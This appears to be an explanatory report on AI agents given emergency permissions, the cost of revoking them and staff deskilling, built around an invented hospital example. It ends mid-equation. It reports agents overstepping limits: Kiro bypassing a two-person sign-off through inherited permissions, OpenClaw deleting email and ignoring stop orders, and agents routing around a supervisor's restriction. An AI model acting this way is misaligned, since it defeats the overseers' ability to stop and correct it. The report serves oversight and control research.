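# Operational dependence on an AI agent given emergency powers, and the cost of revoking them

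## What it means to give an AI agent emergency powers and take them back

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts and other software. Companies and public bodies use agents to sort security alerts, write code, answer customers and place orders, and they usually limit each agent to the systems its job requires. In an emergency, they may temporarily grant an agent permissions beyond its normal ones. This grant is called an elevation, and formally withdrawing it is called revocation. Revocation may take an administrator a few minutes, but returning to the earlier way of working can take far longer because staff, procedures, other software and outside firms may have adapted to the agent's wider role.

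### Permission and capability

An agent's capabilities are the actions it is able to perform, and its permissions are the actions the organisation's systems allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, treats the two as separate attributes. The AI model selects an action, and the agent's privileges determine whether the agent can carry it out. An administrator can therefore widen or narrow an agent's role without changing the model.

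An AI agent can do more when its permissions change, even if it gains no new skill. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off because it had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions. The same paper describes how the problem can also develop more slowly, when an agent keeps access that a user granted for one task during later tasks that the user never had in mind.

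Giving an agent emergency powers can also change how closely people watch it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates what an agent can reach from how far it acts without human involvement. It treats the two as a trade-off, in which an agent with little reach may safely have more autonomy, while one that needs wide reach requires human oversight at the consequential steps. In an emergency, the organisation wants the agent to reach more systems but has fewer people free to check what it does there.

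### How break-glass access works

Security staff call emergency elevation "break-glass" access, after the pane in front of a fire alarm. Hospitals have long had a version of it for human staff. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes how a clinician may override the normal access controls in a true emergency but must justify doing so, and how the system automatically logs the access for later review.

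The US standards agency NIST, in its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, allows organisations to skip the normal approval process when they activate an emergency account in a crisis. The control for such accounts has the system remove or disable them automatically after a set period, rather than at an administrator's convenience. (NIST separates these from "accounts of last resort", which organisations keep for occasions such as a network failure and which have no expiry date.) *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) proposes a stricter design, in which the emergency or "break-glass" account has no permissions by default and can only request them. Several authorised people must approve each request, and every activation immediately alerts the security team.

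Requiring several approvers can delay an emergency response, especially at night. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of two-person approval where public safety depends on an immediate response, and leaves them to weigh it. Approvers should be people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would bar agents from changing their own privileges, and would have designers or operators decide which actions need human approval. They also want delegations to have expiry timers and a record of who passed which permission to whom.

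Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends logging the agent's identity, the role it was using, the scope of that role, the resource, the action, the time, the person on whose behalf it acted, and identifiers that link one step to the next. The role matters most when someone revokes the agent's emergency powers, because without it nobody can separate what the agent did under those powers from its ordinary work.

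Microsoft also advises keeping the agent's identity constant and putting the time limit on the extra permissions, so that the agent returns to its baseline role when the work is done. It warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. That is right, but an expiry date only forces someone to decide whether to renew the access, and they can still choose to renew it.

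There is some old evidence on how well these safeguards work, though it concerns people rather than AI agents. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose records system relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that they were no longer exceptional. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was infeasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users authorised their own access to patient records, opening about half of 100,000 records this way. All of this access could have met a requirement for a justification and a log entry.

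### A hospital after a ransomware attack

From here on, this report uses an invented example. Ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, hits a hospital group. Before the attack, the group used an AI agent only to sort security alerts so that analysts saw the urgent ones first. On the day of the attack, management gives the agent four more powers for 30 days: to isolate machines from the network, reset staff accounts, reroute laboratory orders to whichever laboratory can process them, and buy extra capacity from suppliers. Management renews the grant on day 30 and again on day 60, extending it to day 90.

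The AI agent is the only unusual part of this scenario. The University of Mississippi Medical Center's *We Press On* (2026), a February message from its vice chancellor, describes a ransomware attack that took down the electronic health record and the telephones.

Staff at the University of Mississippi Medical Center switched to paper for notes and patient orders, as they had prepared to do. Inpatient care continued and the emergency departments stayed open, but the center cancelled elective procedures and clinics across the state for two days. A cyberattack on Brockton Hospital on April 6 forced ambulances to divert and delayed laboratory work, and a spokesperson expected staff to keep using paper for two more weeks, according to Security Boulevard's *Brockton Hospital cyberattack keeps downtime procedures in place as recovery continues* (2026).

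A hospital in that position has reason to want an agent's help. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) judged that agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. But in guidance it co-wrote in May, it advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. The hypothetical hospital goes against that advice on its first day, for reasons most managers would understand.

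The two renewals may have different causes. Suppose that on day 30 technicians are still rebuilding servers, so the attack justifies the extension. By day 60 the servers are back, but the laboratory manager asks who will route the orders if the agent stops. The justification is now the way work was rearranged during the emergency. This is operational dependence, meaning that the service would fall below its pre-emergency level if the agent returned to its old role. That test is of little use until the original damage is repaired, because the service is below that level anyway.

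### Demotion, shutdown and replacement

Demotion is the agent's actual return to its earlier, narrower role while it keeps running. The hospital's agent would go on sorting alerts but stop doing the other four things. A shutdown would end the alert sorting too. In a replacement, a new product may take over the whole wider role, leaving the hospital as reliant on an agent as before. The removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from US military systems in 2026 is therefore only an analogy for demotion.

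*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, uses "tier demotions" to mean moving an agent to a lower level of autonomy. Teams keep a register of what they have delegated, at what level and why, and must be able to hand each task back to a person without friction or stigma. The stated reason is that organisations under productivity pressure ratchet delegation upward. This is a sensible design principle, but it assumes that someone who can take over the task is still there.

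### Three tests of a withdrawal

On day 90 the hospital decides to take the powers back. Whether it has succeeded depends on which of three things one checks.

The cancellation test is whether the permission is gone. Microsoft wants a shutdown mechanism to invalidate credentials and tokens, and every connected system to recheck the agent's authority on each call. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, and an attacker exploits them to reach functions that should have required a fresh check.

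The effects test is whether what the permission allowed has stopped. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, watched an agent called OpenClaw mass-delete her email. It kept going when she used her phone to order it to stop, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. At the hospital the effects could last longer. A routing rule the agent wrote may keep sending blood samples to an outside laboratory, and capacity it ordered on day 88 may arrive on day 100. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Once people or other systems have acted on an output, stopping its source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place.

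The service test is whether the work still gets done acceptably, and somebody has to define "acceptably" beforehand. Mississippi's paper procedures would pass if the standard were safe inpatient care but fail if it were a normal week of clinics.

Dependence concerns the service test, but it can keep the hospital from ever reaching the other two tests. If managers expect laboratory results to slow down on day 91, they have a reason to leave the permission in place on day 90, so nobody presses the administrator's button even though it works.

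### Why the power to stop an agent may go unused

Sienicki and Sienicki make this argument in a paper about much larger dangers, including human extinction. They start from the common reply that people can always switch a computer off. They argue that this reply holds if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Dependence makes the last condition harder to meet. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet find it increasingly difficult to do so because it has no workable alternative.

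Just as important, they add that an organisation can avoid that position by making the system easier to stop. It can maintain fallbacks that do not rely on the system, keep people who still know the work, and rehearse the handover. A fallback here means the people, procedures and tools that would do the work if the agent returned to its old role. It has to be independent of whatever has gone wrong. A second copy of the hospital's agent, running on the same model, would keep laboratory orders moving during a breakdown but would not help much if the model's judgement were at fault.

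The paper expresses the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

*C*<sub>int</sub> = *f*(*L*, *O*, *A*, *I*, *D*, *B*)

Here *L* is the ability to locate the process, *O* how observable its behaviour is, *A* the availability of effective authority, *I* the ability to isolate components, *D* the dependence of important functions on the system, and *B* the availability of independent fallback capacity. The paper doesn't specify the form of *f* or provide a calibrated scale. The expression is effectively a checklist, useful mainly because it separates authority from dependence. The hospital can have full authority to revoke the agent's powers and still depend on the agent too much to do so.

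Their argument concerns disabling a system, and demotion is milder. The hospital keeps its alert sorting, so it should lose no more service than it would in a shutdown. But a demoted agent is still there, and one approval can restore its powers the first time the laboratory falls behind, so the pressure to restore them may continue after they are withdrawn.

Reliance on an AI agent is not a fault in itself. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) calls dependence "governable" when people can observe it, it suits the role, and it preserves the human abilities the work still needs.

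If the agent routes laboratory orders better than the old arrangement did, the hospital may have good reason to keep it in that role. Demoting it would then mean losing the better routing and also dealing with lock-in, the disruption that occurs only because others have come to rely on the agent. Renewal is worrying when management grants it for lack of any other way to run the laboratory.

### The kinds of evidence available

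In no documented case has an AI agent been given temporary emergency powers and then kept them because others had come to depend on it when someone tried to demote it. The Kiro and OpenClaw incidents are direct evidence about agents, but they concern permissions and stopping an agent, and an organisation's reliance was not the deciding factor in either. The evidence from hospital access logs and ransomware attacks comes from real institutions under pressure, but it concerns people and ordinary computer systems instead of AI agents.

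Official guidance contains recommendations and invented scenarios. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent broad access, and over time other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. This is close to the subject, but the harm comes from an attacker who inherits the agent's privileges, and nobody tries to demote the agent. Sienicki and Sienicki describe their analysis as conceptual. Testing their claim on a case like the hospital's would require records of how well the laboratory ran before the attack, while the agent had emergency powers, and after it returned to sorting alerts.

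## How to measure the cost of demotion

On day 90 the hospital's managers must decide whether to take back the agent's four emergency powers, and one manager objects that demoting the agent would cost too much. That cost has two parts, which the hospital can measure separately: the loss of the agent's better routing and the lock-in that has built up around the agent.

### Forgone benefit and lock-in cost

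Let *v*<sub>A</sub> be the service's daily value with the elevated agent, *v*<sub>0</sub> its daily value under the pre-emergency arrangement, and *v*<sub>F</sub> its daily value under the fallback that would take over on demotion. The unit could be money or, for a laboratory, the number of results that arrive on time, weighted by urgency. All three values must assume the same working equipment. If half the servers are down, every arrangement does worse, and that loss is due to the ransomware rather than the demotion.

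On each day after demotion the hospital loses *v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>F</sub>, which splits into two parts:

*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>F</sub> = (*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>) + (*v*<sub>0</sub> − *v*<sub>F</sub>)

The first bracket is the agent's advantage over the old arrangement. Over a planning horizon of *T* days it adds up to the forgone benefit:

*B* = *T*(*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>)

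The second bracket is the amount by which the fallback falls short of the old arrangement, perhaps because staff are out of practice or have moved to other jobs. The hospital adds up these daily shortfalls until the fallback recovers, then adds two one-off costs, to get the lock-in cost:

*L* = *S* + *K* + Σ(*v*<sub>0</sub> − *v*<sub>F</sub>)

*S* is the switching work, such as retraining staff and reconfiguring software. *K* is the cost of unwinding the contracts, promises, reservations and settled expectations that the agent created with other parties. The full cost of demotion is *C* = *B* + *L*.

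On the other side is *h*, the expected daily harm from keeping the elevation. If the elevated agent has a 1% chance each day of making an error that costs 2,500 units, *h* is 25. Only harm that demotion would remove counts here, so mistakes in alert sorting stay out of it. The hospital should demote the agent when *hT* is greater than *C*. Dividing *C* by *T* gives the break-even level of harm:

*h*\* = (*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>) + *L*/*T*

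In words, the harm has to exceed the agent's daily advantage plus the lock-in cost spread over the horizon.

### The hospital on day 5 and on day 90

No documented case supplies values for these terms, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Demotion on day 5 | Demotion on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily value with the elevated agent, *v*<sub>A</sub> | 100 | 100 |
| Daily value of the old arrangement, *v*<sub>0</sub> | 80 | 80 |
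| Planning horizon, *T* | 90 days | 90 days |
| **Forgone benefit, *B*** | **1,800** | **1,800** |
| Switching work, *S* | 5 | 120 |
| Unwinding commitments, *K* | 0 | 80 |
| Fallback, *v*<sub>F</sub> | starts at 78, recovers in 4 days | starts at 50, recovers in 60 days |
| Sum of daily shortfalls | 4 | 900 |
| **Lock-in cost, *L*** | **9** | **1,100** |
| Cost of demotion, *C* | 1,809 | 2,900 |
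| Break-even daily harm, *h*\* | 20.1 | 32.2 |

The shortfalls are based on a straight-line recovery. On day 5 the fallback begins 2 units below the old arrangement and closes the gap in 4 days, so the average shortfall is 1 unit and the total is 4. On day 90 it begins 30 units below and takes 60 days, for an average of 15 and a total of 900.

Suppose an agent has an expected harm of 25 a day, or 2,250 over the horizon. That exceeds the cost of demotion on day 5 but not on day 90, so the hospital should demote the agent on day 5 but keep it on day 90. The decision changes because the hospital's condition has changed, while the agent's risk and performance have stayed the same.

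The lock-in cost rises by 1,091 units between the two dates, or about 13 a day. A manager who compares only the agent's advantage with its risk when renewing the grant will miss this increase. The hospital incurs the lock-in cost only if it eventually demotes the agent, but it planned to do so when it granted the powers.

Whether to demote the agent also depends on how far ahead the managers look, because the hospital incurs the lock-in cost once while the harm continues every day. With harm at 25 and the agent's advantage at 20, demotion gains 5 units a day and takes 220 days to make up the lock-in cost of 1,100. Over a one-year horizon, the break-even harm on day 90 is only 23, so the hospital should demote the agent after all. Over a 30-day horizon, the break-even is about 49, even though the managers then count only the first 30 days of the fallback's shortfall. Guidance on emergency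 access recommends short grants, and they are good security practice. But managers who renew the grant for 30 days at a time, and judge each renewal over only those 30 days, will decide against demotion every time.

The table holds the agent's advantage at 20 on both dates. In practice, it would probably shrink as the emergency ended and there were no more infected machines to isolate. If *v*<sub>A</sub> fell to 82 by day 90, the forgone benefit would drop from 1,800 to 180. The lock-in cost would remain 1,100 until someone rebuilt the fallback, because staff would still need retraining and suppliers would still hold their contracts. An agent with an expected harm of 10 a day would cause 900 units of harm over the horizon. That would easily justify demotion if nobody had come to rely on the agent. But the lock-in cost raises the total cost of demotion to 1,280, which is more than the expected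 harm, so the agent would stay.

### Does a high cost just show that the agent is useful?

A high cost of removal is a sign of the agent's success when the cost is forgone benefit, which is high only if the agent does better than the old arrangement. A defender of the agent can't make the same argument from lock-in cost, because it can be high even if the agent does no better.

Suppose the agent is slightly worse than what it replaced, with *v*<sub>A</sub> at 78 and *v*<sub>0</sub> at 80. Over a 90-day horizon, the forgone benefit is −180, since the hospital would gain from having its old arrangement back. But with the day-90 lock-in cost of 1,100, the cost of demotion is still 920. The hospital would therefore keep an agent that does the job worse than people did, even if it also caused about 10 units of harm a day.

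Williamson (2009) gives a more careful version of the defence in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Transaction Cost Economics*. He presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place with an expected net gain, after counting the cost of putting it in place. He proposed this "remediableness" criterion because policy analysts often compared real institutions with ideal ones that nobody could build.

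On day 90, the criterion favours keeping the hospital's agent elevated. The elevated agent is worth 75 a day after subtracting its expected harm of 25, and the old arrangement is worth 80. Switching back would therefore gain 5 a day, or 450 over 90 days, which is less than the 1,100 it costs to switch. The cost formula gives the same answer, and I see no way to avoid it for a manager who really is limited to 90 days.

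But "efficient to keep" is a weaker verdict than "useful". Williamson treats the presumption as rebuttable, for instance where the obstacles to change are unfair, and says sunk costs may justify *delaying* a better alternative. Delay fits this case because the switch breaks even after 220 days. The criterion also considers only what happens from day 90 onward, so meeting it does not justify the two renewals that let the lock-in cost grow from 9 to 1,100.

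### Williamson's "fundamental transformation"

Economists have studied how this kind of cost builds up between firms. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, examined how competition changes after a buyer chooses a supplier. Many firms may bid for the first contract. If the work requires nothing specialised, the winner gains no lasting advantage and must match its rivals' offers to keep the business.

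If a buyer and the winning supplier make durable investments that are worth much less in any other relationship, the winner gains an advantage over the losing bidders, and ending the relationship would destroy value. Williamson called this change from competition among many suppliers to mutual dependence between two parties the "fundamental transformation".

The investments can be intangible as well as physical. Staff learn by doing, the two sides develop a specialised language, and the individuals who deal with each other come to trust each other. All of this builds up during the contract, so the buyer cannot see it at signing. Williamson adds in his Nobel lecture that the loss of competition extends to contract renewal.

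On day 1 the hospital could have asked agency staff, a regional laboratory or another vendor's agent to route its orders. By the renewal on day 60, the hospital's laboratory technicians know the agent's status codes, outside laboratories send their confirmations to its account, and one supervisor has learned which of its routings to double-check. Switching to a competitor's equally good agent would mean redoing this work, so it may cost more overall even if the competitor charges less.

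Williamson also worried about bargaining. Once two parties depend on each other, both gain from adapting the contract to new circumstances, but each wants as much of the gain as possible, and they may waste it on haggling. With an AI agent, the vendor is the firm with profits to bargain for. If the hospital's only alternative is demotion, the vendor could raise the price by up to 1,100 units over the horizon, about 12 a day, before the hospital would do better to demote the agent. In Williamson's account, the dependence often runs both ways because the supplier has specialised too. A software vendor depends less on any one hospital if it can sell the same agent to others.

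Williamson reports that by 2006 there had been more than 800 empirical tests of the wider theory, with broadly supportive results. The tests concern contracts and the organisation of firms, so they support the hospital example only by analogy.

He also notes that specialisation is partly a design choice, because a buyer and supplier can redesign a product to be less specialised if they accept some loss of performance. The hospital could require its agent to use the laboratory's old order forms. If that reduced service by one unit a day, the hospital would lose 90 units over the horizon, but it might save several hundred if it later demoted the agent.

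### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* suggests one reason the hospital might wait, even though demotion is so easy on day 5. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

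Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, change had become difficult. He attributed this to interdependence, because changing one established technology means changing many others that have grown up around it.

In the hospital table, the managers know that the harm is 25 a day. In practice, they would have only five days of logs on day 5. Suppose they estimate from those logs that the harm is 15. This is below the break-even of 20.1, so they keep the agent. By day 90 they can see from the logs that the harm is 25, but the break-even has risen to 32.2, so they keep it again. They followed the evidence both times, but they should have demoted the agent on day 5, when the true harm was already above the break-even.

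Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little lasting damage. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight his related idea of "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, which is close to lock-in cost. When nobody can know the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less is lost if they turn out badly.

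Croy has a good objection. Corrigibility costs money, and it is hardest to judge how much to spend on it when a technology is new. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Some mistakes will also be too trivial to justify elaborate precautions, and when a problem is urgent, as it is for a hospital under attack, it may be reasonable to choose a less flexible course.

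His objection is strongest where people know almost nothing about a technology's effects, which he accepts is not true of many technologies. He contrasts the car in 1908 with the electric car in 1990, whose effects people could forecast much better. The hospital's situation is closer to that of the electric car. It has records of how the laboratory performed before the attack, and at each renewal it can estimate the switching work and list the agent's commitments. The fallback's value is harder to estimate from records because the staff may not have used the fallback for weeks, so someone has to try it.

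The hospital should take *v*<sub>0</sub> from its records of the period before the attack. Doctors could order more tests because the agent returns them sooner, and at the new volume the old arrangement would look worse than it ever was. Genus and Stirling describe a similar effect in energy planning, which Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Planners build extra supply for the demand they expect, and consumers then use more because the supply is there.

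### When an agent is too embedded to demote

A cost formula lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm. Hospitals do not treat every risk that way, and they cannot let service fall below a certain level even for a day. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026), a research agenda, uses limits of this kind for a group of cooperating AI agents whose supervisor wants to stop one specific effect while the rest of the work continues.

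The supervisor has a set of authorised interventions, *J*<sub>auth</sub>. An intervention is feasible if it keeps risk at or below a ceiling ε and service at or above a floor *u*:

*F* = { *J* in *J*<sub>auth</sub> : Risk(*J*) ≤ ε and Service(*J*) ≥ *u* }

Risk here is the highest probability of the prohibited effect over a fixed period, across a stated range of ways the agents might adapt. Service is the useful work that continues under the intervention. Both depend on the system's history, including what the agents have learned and which tasks they have delegated to each other.

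An agent is "too embedded to demote" exactly when the set *F* is empty, meaning that no available intervention keeps risk under the ceiling and service above the floor. Shutting the agent down satisfies any risk ceiling but fails any service floor above zero.

Han and Boyle represent each intervention as a point on a graph of risk against service. The "revocability frontier" is the lowest risk the supervisor can achieve at each level of service. The acceptable region is a box on the same graph, and *F* is empty when no point on the frontier is in the box.

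Their example is a delivery operation in which planner agents issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every dispatch needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes while deliveries continue elsewhere. Then the checkers start saving verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore failed relays. The next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker passes a saved route through a repaired relay to a dispatcher, which sends vehicles in anyway. Every agent has acted within its role. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but doing so no longer closes the region, and on the graph its risk has risen above the ceiling.

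In a second version, the agents learn the same things, but the supervisor adds a gate before the old restriction fails. The gate releases a vehicle only if it has a current authorisation for its region. Han and Boyle call this planned switch a control handoff. The gate keeps one point inside the box. Throughput and routine compliance look the same in both versions, so the supervisor would discover the difference only by trying to close a region. Han and Boyle admit that the gate is easy to add once someone knows about the bypass, and that new forms of cooperation could open a way around it.

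The delivery restriction fails because it leaves too much risk. At the hospital, revoking the powers may reduce the risk enough, but service then drops too far. Suppose the hospital sets its floor for service at 75. If it demotes the agent on day 5, service starts at 78, which is above the floor. If it waits until day 90, service starts at 50, and the fallback takes 50 days to bring it back to 75. Demotion on day 90 therefore fails the hospital's requirement even if the harm is as high as 40 a day, when the cost formula clearly favours demotion.

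It doesn't follow that the agent is too embedded, because Han and Boyle count a policy carried out over time as an intervention, and the hospital could therefore demote the agent in stages. It could take back purchasing and account resets immediately, then take back order routing one laboratory at a time. *F* is empty only if every such staged option also fails, because either service still drops too far or the agent remains too dangerous during the handover. A manager who says the agent is too embedded should be able to say which staged options the hospital has considered.

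The verdict also depends on who chooses the limits. If the laboratory manager sets the floor at 85, a return to the old arrangement can never pass, because even at full strength it delivered only 80. A floor above the pre-emergency level makes the agent's advantage a requirement. Han and Boyle say that someone must be explicitly responsible for setting the ceiling and the floor, because the choice determines whose risk and whose service count.

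They have not yet tested any of this on a working system. They propose an experiment that would copy one group of agents into several branches, vary what the agents remember and how they delegate, and then issue the same restriction in every branch. This would show how often a restriction stops working as agents learn. Measuring the hospital's problem would also require human staff and a fallback that can get worse.

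### The proposed "reversibility threshold"

Lock-in cost in the hospital example is large but finite, and the fallback recovers in 60 days. By contrast, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which normal institutional processes cannot restore lost human capacity. The paper is about governments that hand decisions to artificial general intelligence over decades. Past the threshold, rebuilding human expertise would still be possible in principle, but it would take so much investment for so long that no institution would choose it.

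The underlying model is short. Writing *H* for human capacity, to keep it apart from the cost *C*, it is:

*H*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *H*<sub>*t*</sub>(1 − δ*D*<sub>*t*</sub> − α·*U*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*D* is the share of decisions people have delegated, and *U* is 1 when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the yearly loss from delegation, δ, at 8% and the yearly loss from disuse, α, at 9%. The model reaches the threshold in 15 to 20 years with these values, 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss, and 8 to 12 years with faster ones. Sahoo concludes that the existence of a threshold is robust, though its date is uncertain.

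That conclusion does not follow. The equation has terms for losing capacity but none for regaining it, so *H* can fall or stay level but never rise. Any steady loss will eventually take it below any chosen level, which is why the threshold appears under every set of parameters. Sahoo also reports that capacity begins to recover under a full set of institutional reforms, but the equation as printed cannot produce a recovery.

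The paper gives no number for the threshold either, and the date when capacity falls to it depends on that number. If people delegate everything from the first year and their skills go unused, capacity falls by 17% a year. It would then reach a threshold set at half its original level in under 4 years, one set at a tenth in about 12, and one set at a twentieth in about 16. Sahoo leaves the real value as a research question.

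The paper's empirical test uses US federal budgets instead of data on AI. Inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and did not recover when the economy did. This may show that emergency budgets crowd out prevention, but it cannot show that the government had become unable to restore the money, since it may have chosen not to. Sahoo also gives the 2007 sum as roughly 86% of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the federal government spent trillions that year.

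*The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a rival model with a different threshold, the AI's level of capability. A small improvement past that threshold causes a sudden drop in human capability. Recovery is possible but extremely slow. In the model, a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it, though this figure is not based on observation. People could test whether human capability drops suddenly as AI improves and whether it recovers much more slowly than it declined, as the model predicts.

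Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether delegation remains reversible in practice, and an organisation could start to answer this without either model. The hospital could hand a small share of its laboratory orders back to staff at each renewal and record how long they took to regain their pre-attack performance. If recovery took 4 days at first, then 20, 40 and 60 days at later renewals, lock-in would be growing steadily with no sign of a threshold. A jump from 20 days to no recovery would be evidence for a threshold.

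## How staff lose the ability and the wish to work without the agent

In the hospital example, the fallback is worth 78 units a day on day 5 and only 50 on day 90. Changes in the laboratory staff could account for part of that decline. Once the agent routes the orders, staff lose track of where each one stands. Their unused skills begin to decay, and in time they may find it unacceptable to do the work by hand. Staff lose track within hours but can take years to lose a skill, so a 90-day emergency could cause some of these changes without the others.

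Most of the evidence on these changes concerns AI tools that help one person with one kind of task, so it applies to the hospital only by analogy. The closest match is a study of programmers who use AI agents in their ordinary work, though they did not start using them because of an emergency.

### Losing track of the work

Before the agent has permission to route laboratory orders, a shift supervisor has to know, for example, that one laboratory is two hours behind and another has run out of a reagent, because she needs this information to route orders herself. The agent can take over as soon as management grants permission. She then no longer needs to keep track of the laboratories, and what she last knew is out of date by the next shift.

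*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) separates attention from competence in its theory of how people give up control to AI systems. Over minutes to hours, someone who receives a steady flow of results from an AI system can slip from making decisions into passively accepting them. They can recover by reducing the flow of information and deliberately making decisions again. Competence builds up through practice and fades with disuse over weeks to years. The theory is untested, but it draws on decades of automation research, which found that people who take back control after a long automated stretch react late and make more mistakes.

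A short briefing might be enough to bring the supervisor up to date, so this loss adds little difficulty to a planned demotion, but an abrupt one is harder. If the hospital revokes the agent's powers at night because the agent has just sent urgent samples to a closed laboratory, staff have to take over when they know least. A briefing also restores only attention, and Margondai and colleagues warn that a person whose competence has eroded may feel in control again without being able to do the work.

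### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most direct evidence that professionals get worse at unaided work after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed software to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. From late 2021, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before installation with unaided ones from the three months after.

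The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on the days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill this way.

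But the study used past records and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the study's two periods. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have differed in ways that were not recorded. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution about concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

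Another figure from the same study strengthens that doubt. On the days *with* AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is also lower than the 28.4% the doctors had managed before they had any AI at all. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure had pulled down the unaided rate, so that the software looked more helpful than it was. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients would also have lowered both rates, though, and the study cannot separate these explanations. (The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.)

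Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice seems an unlikely reason, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and those 648 procedures are not far below the 795 they did before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the software was off. They point to one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If so, the Polish doctors lost attention more than skill, and their attention might have recovered quickly once the software was permanently removed.

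A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when the software is removed. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in a fixed order, first before AI, then with it, and finally after its removal. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

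| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Six doctors declined, five improved and two stayed the same. The estimate for the experienced doctors is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as in Poland. However, the measures differed, since the Norwegian doctors judged the size of polyps by eye and did not wait for a laboratory to confirm adenomas. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

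Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, so the effect may fade once the AI is removed. A less comforting possibility is that the experienced Norwegians lost no skill because they had never relied on the software. It did not improve their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that such doctors may be averse to it.

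The Norwegian design is the better match for a hospital planning to demote its agent, because the agent would stop routing orders altogether. But the design could easily miss a short dip in performance. The experienced doctors' colonoscopies in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after their colonoscopies with AI. A two-week drop at the start of that phase would barely affect its total, but a manager might restore the agent's powers after only two bad weeks of laboratory results.

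### The equations of the "enrichment paradox"

*The enrichment paradox*, the model with a threshold in AI capability, turns the Polish result into a rate of forgetting. Its first equation describes the change in human skill, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

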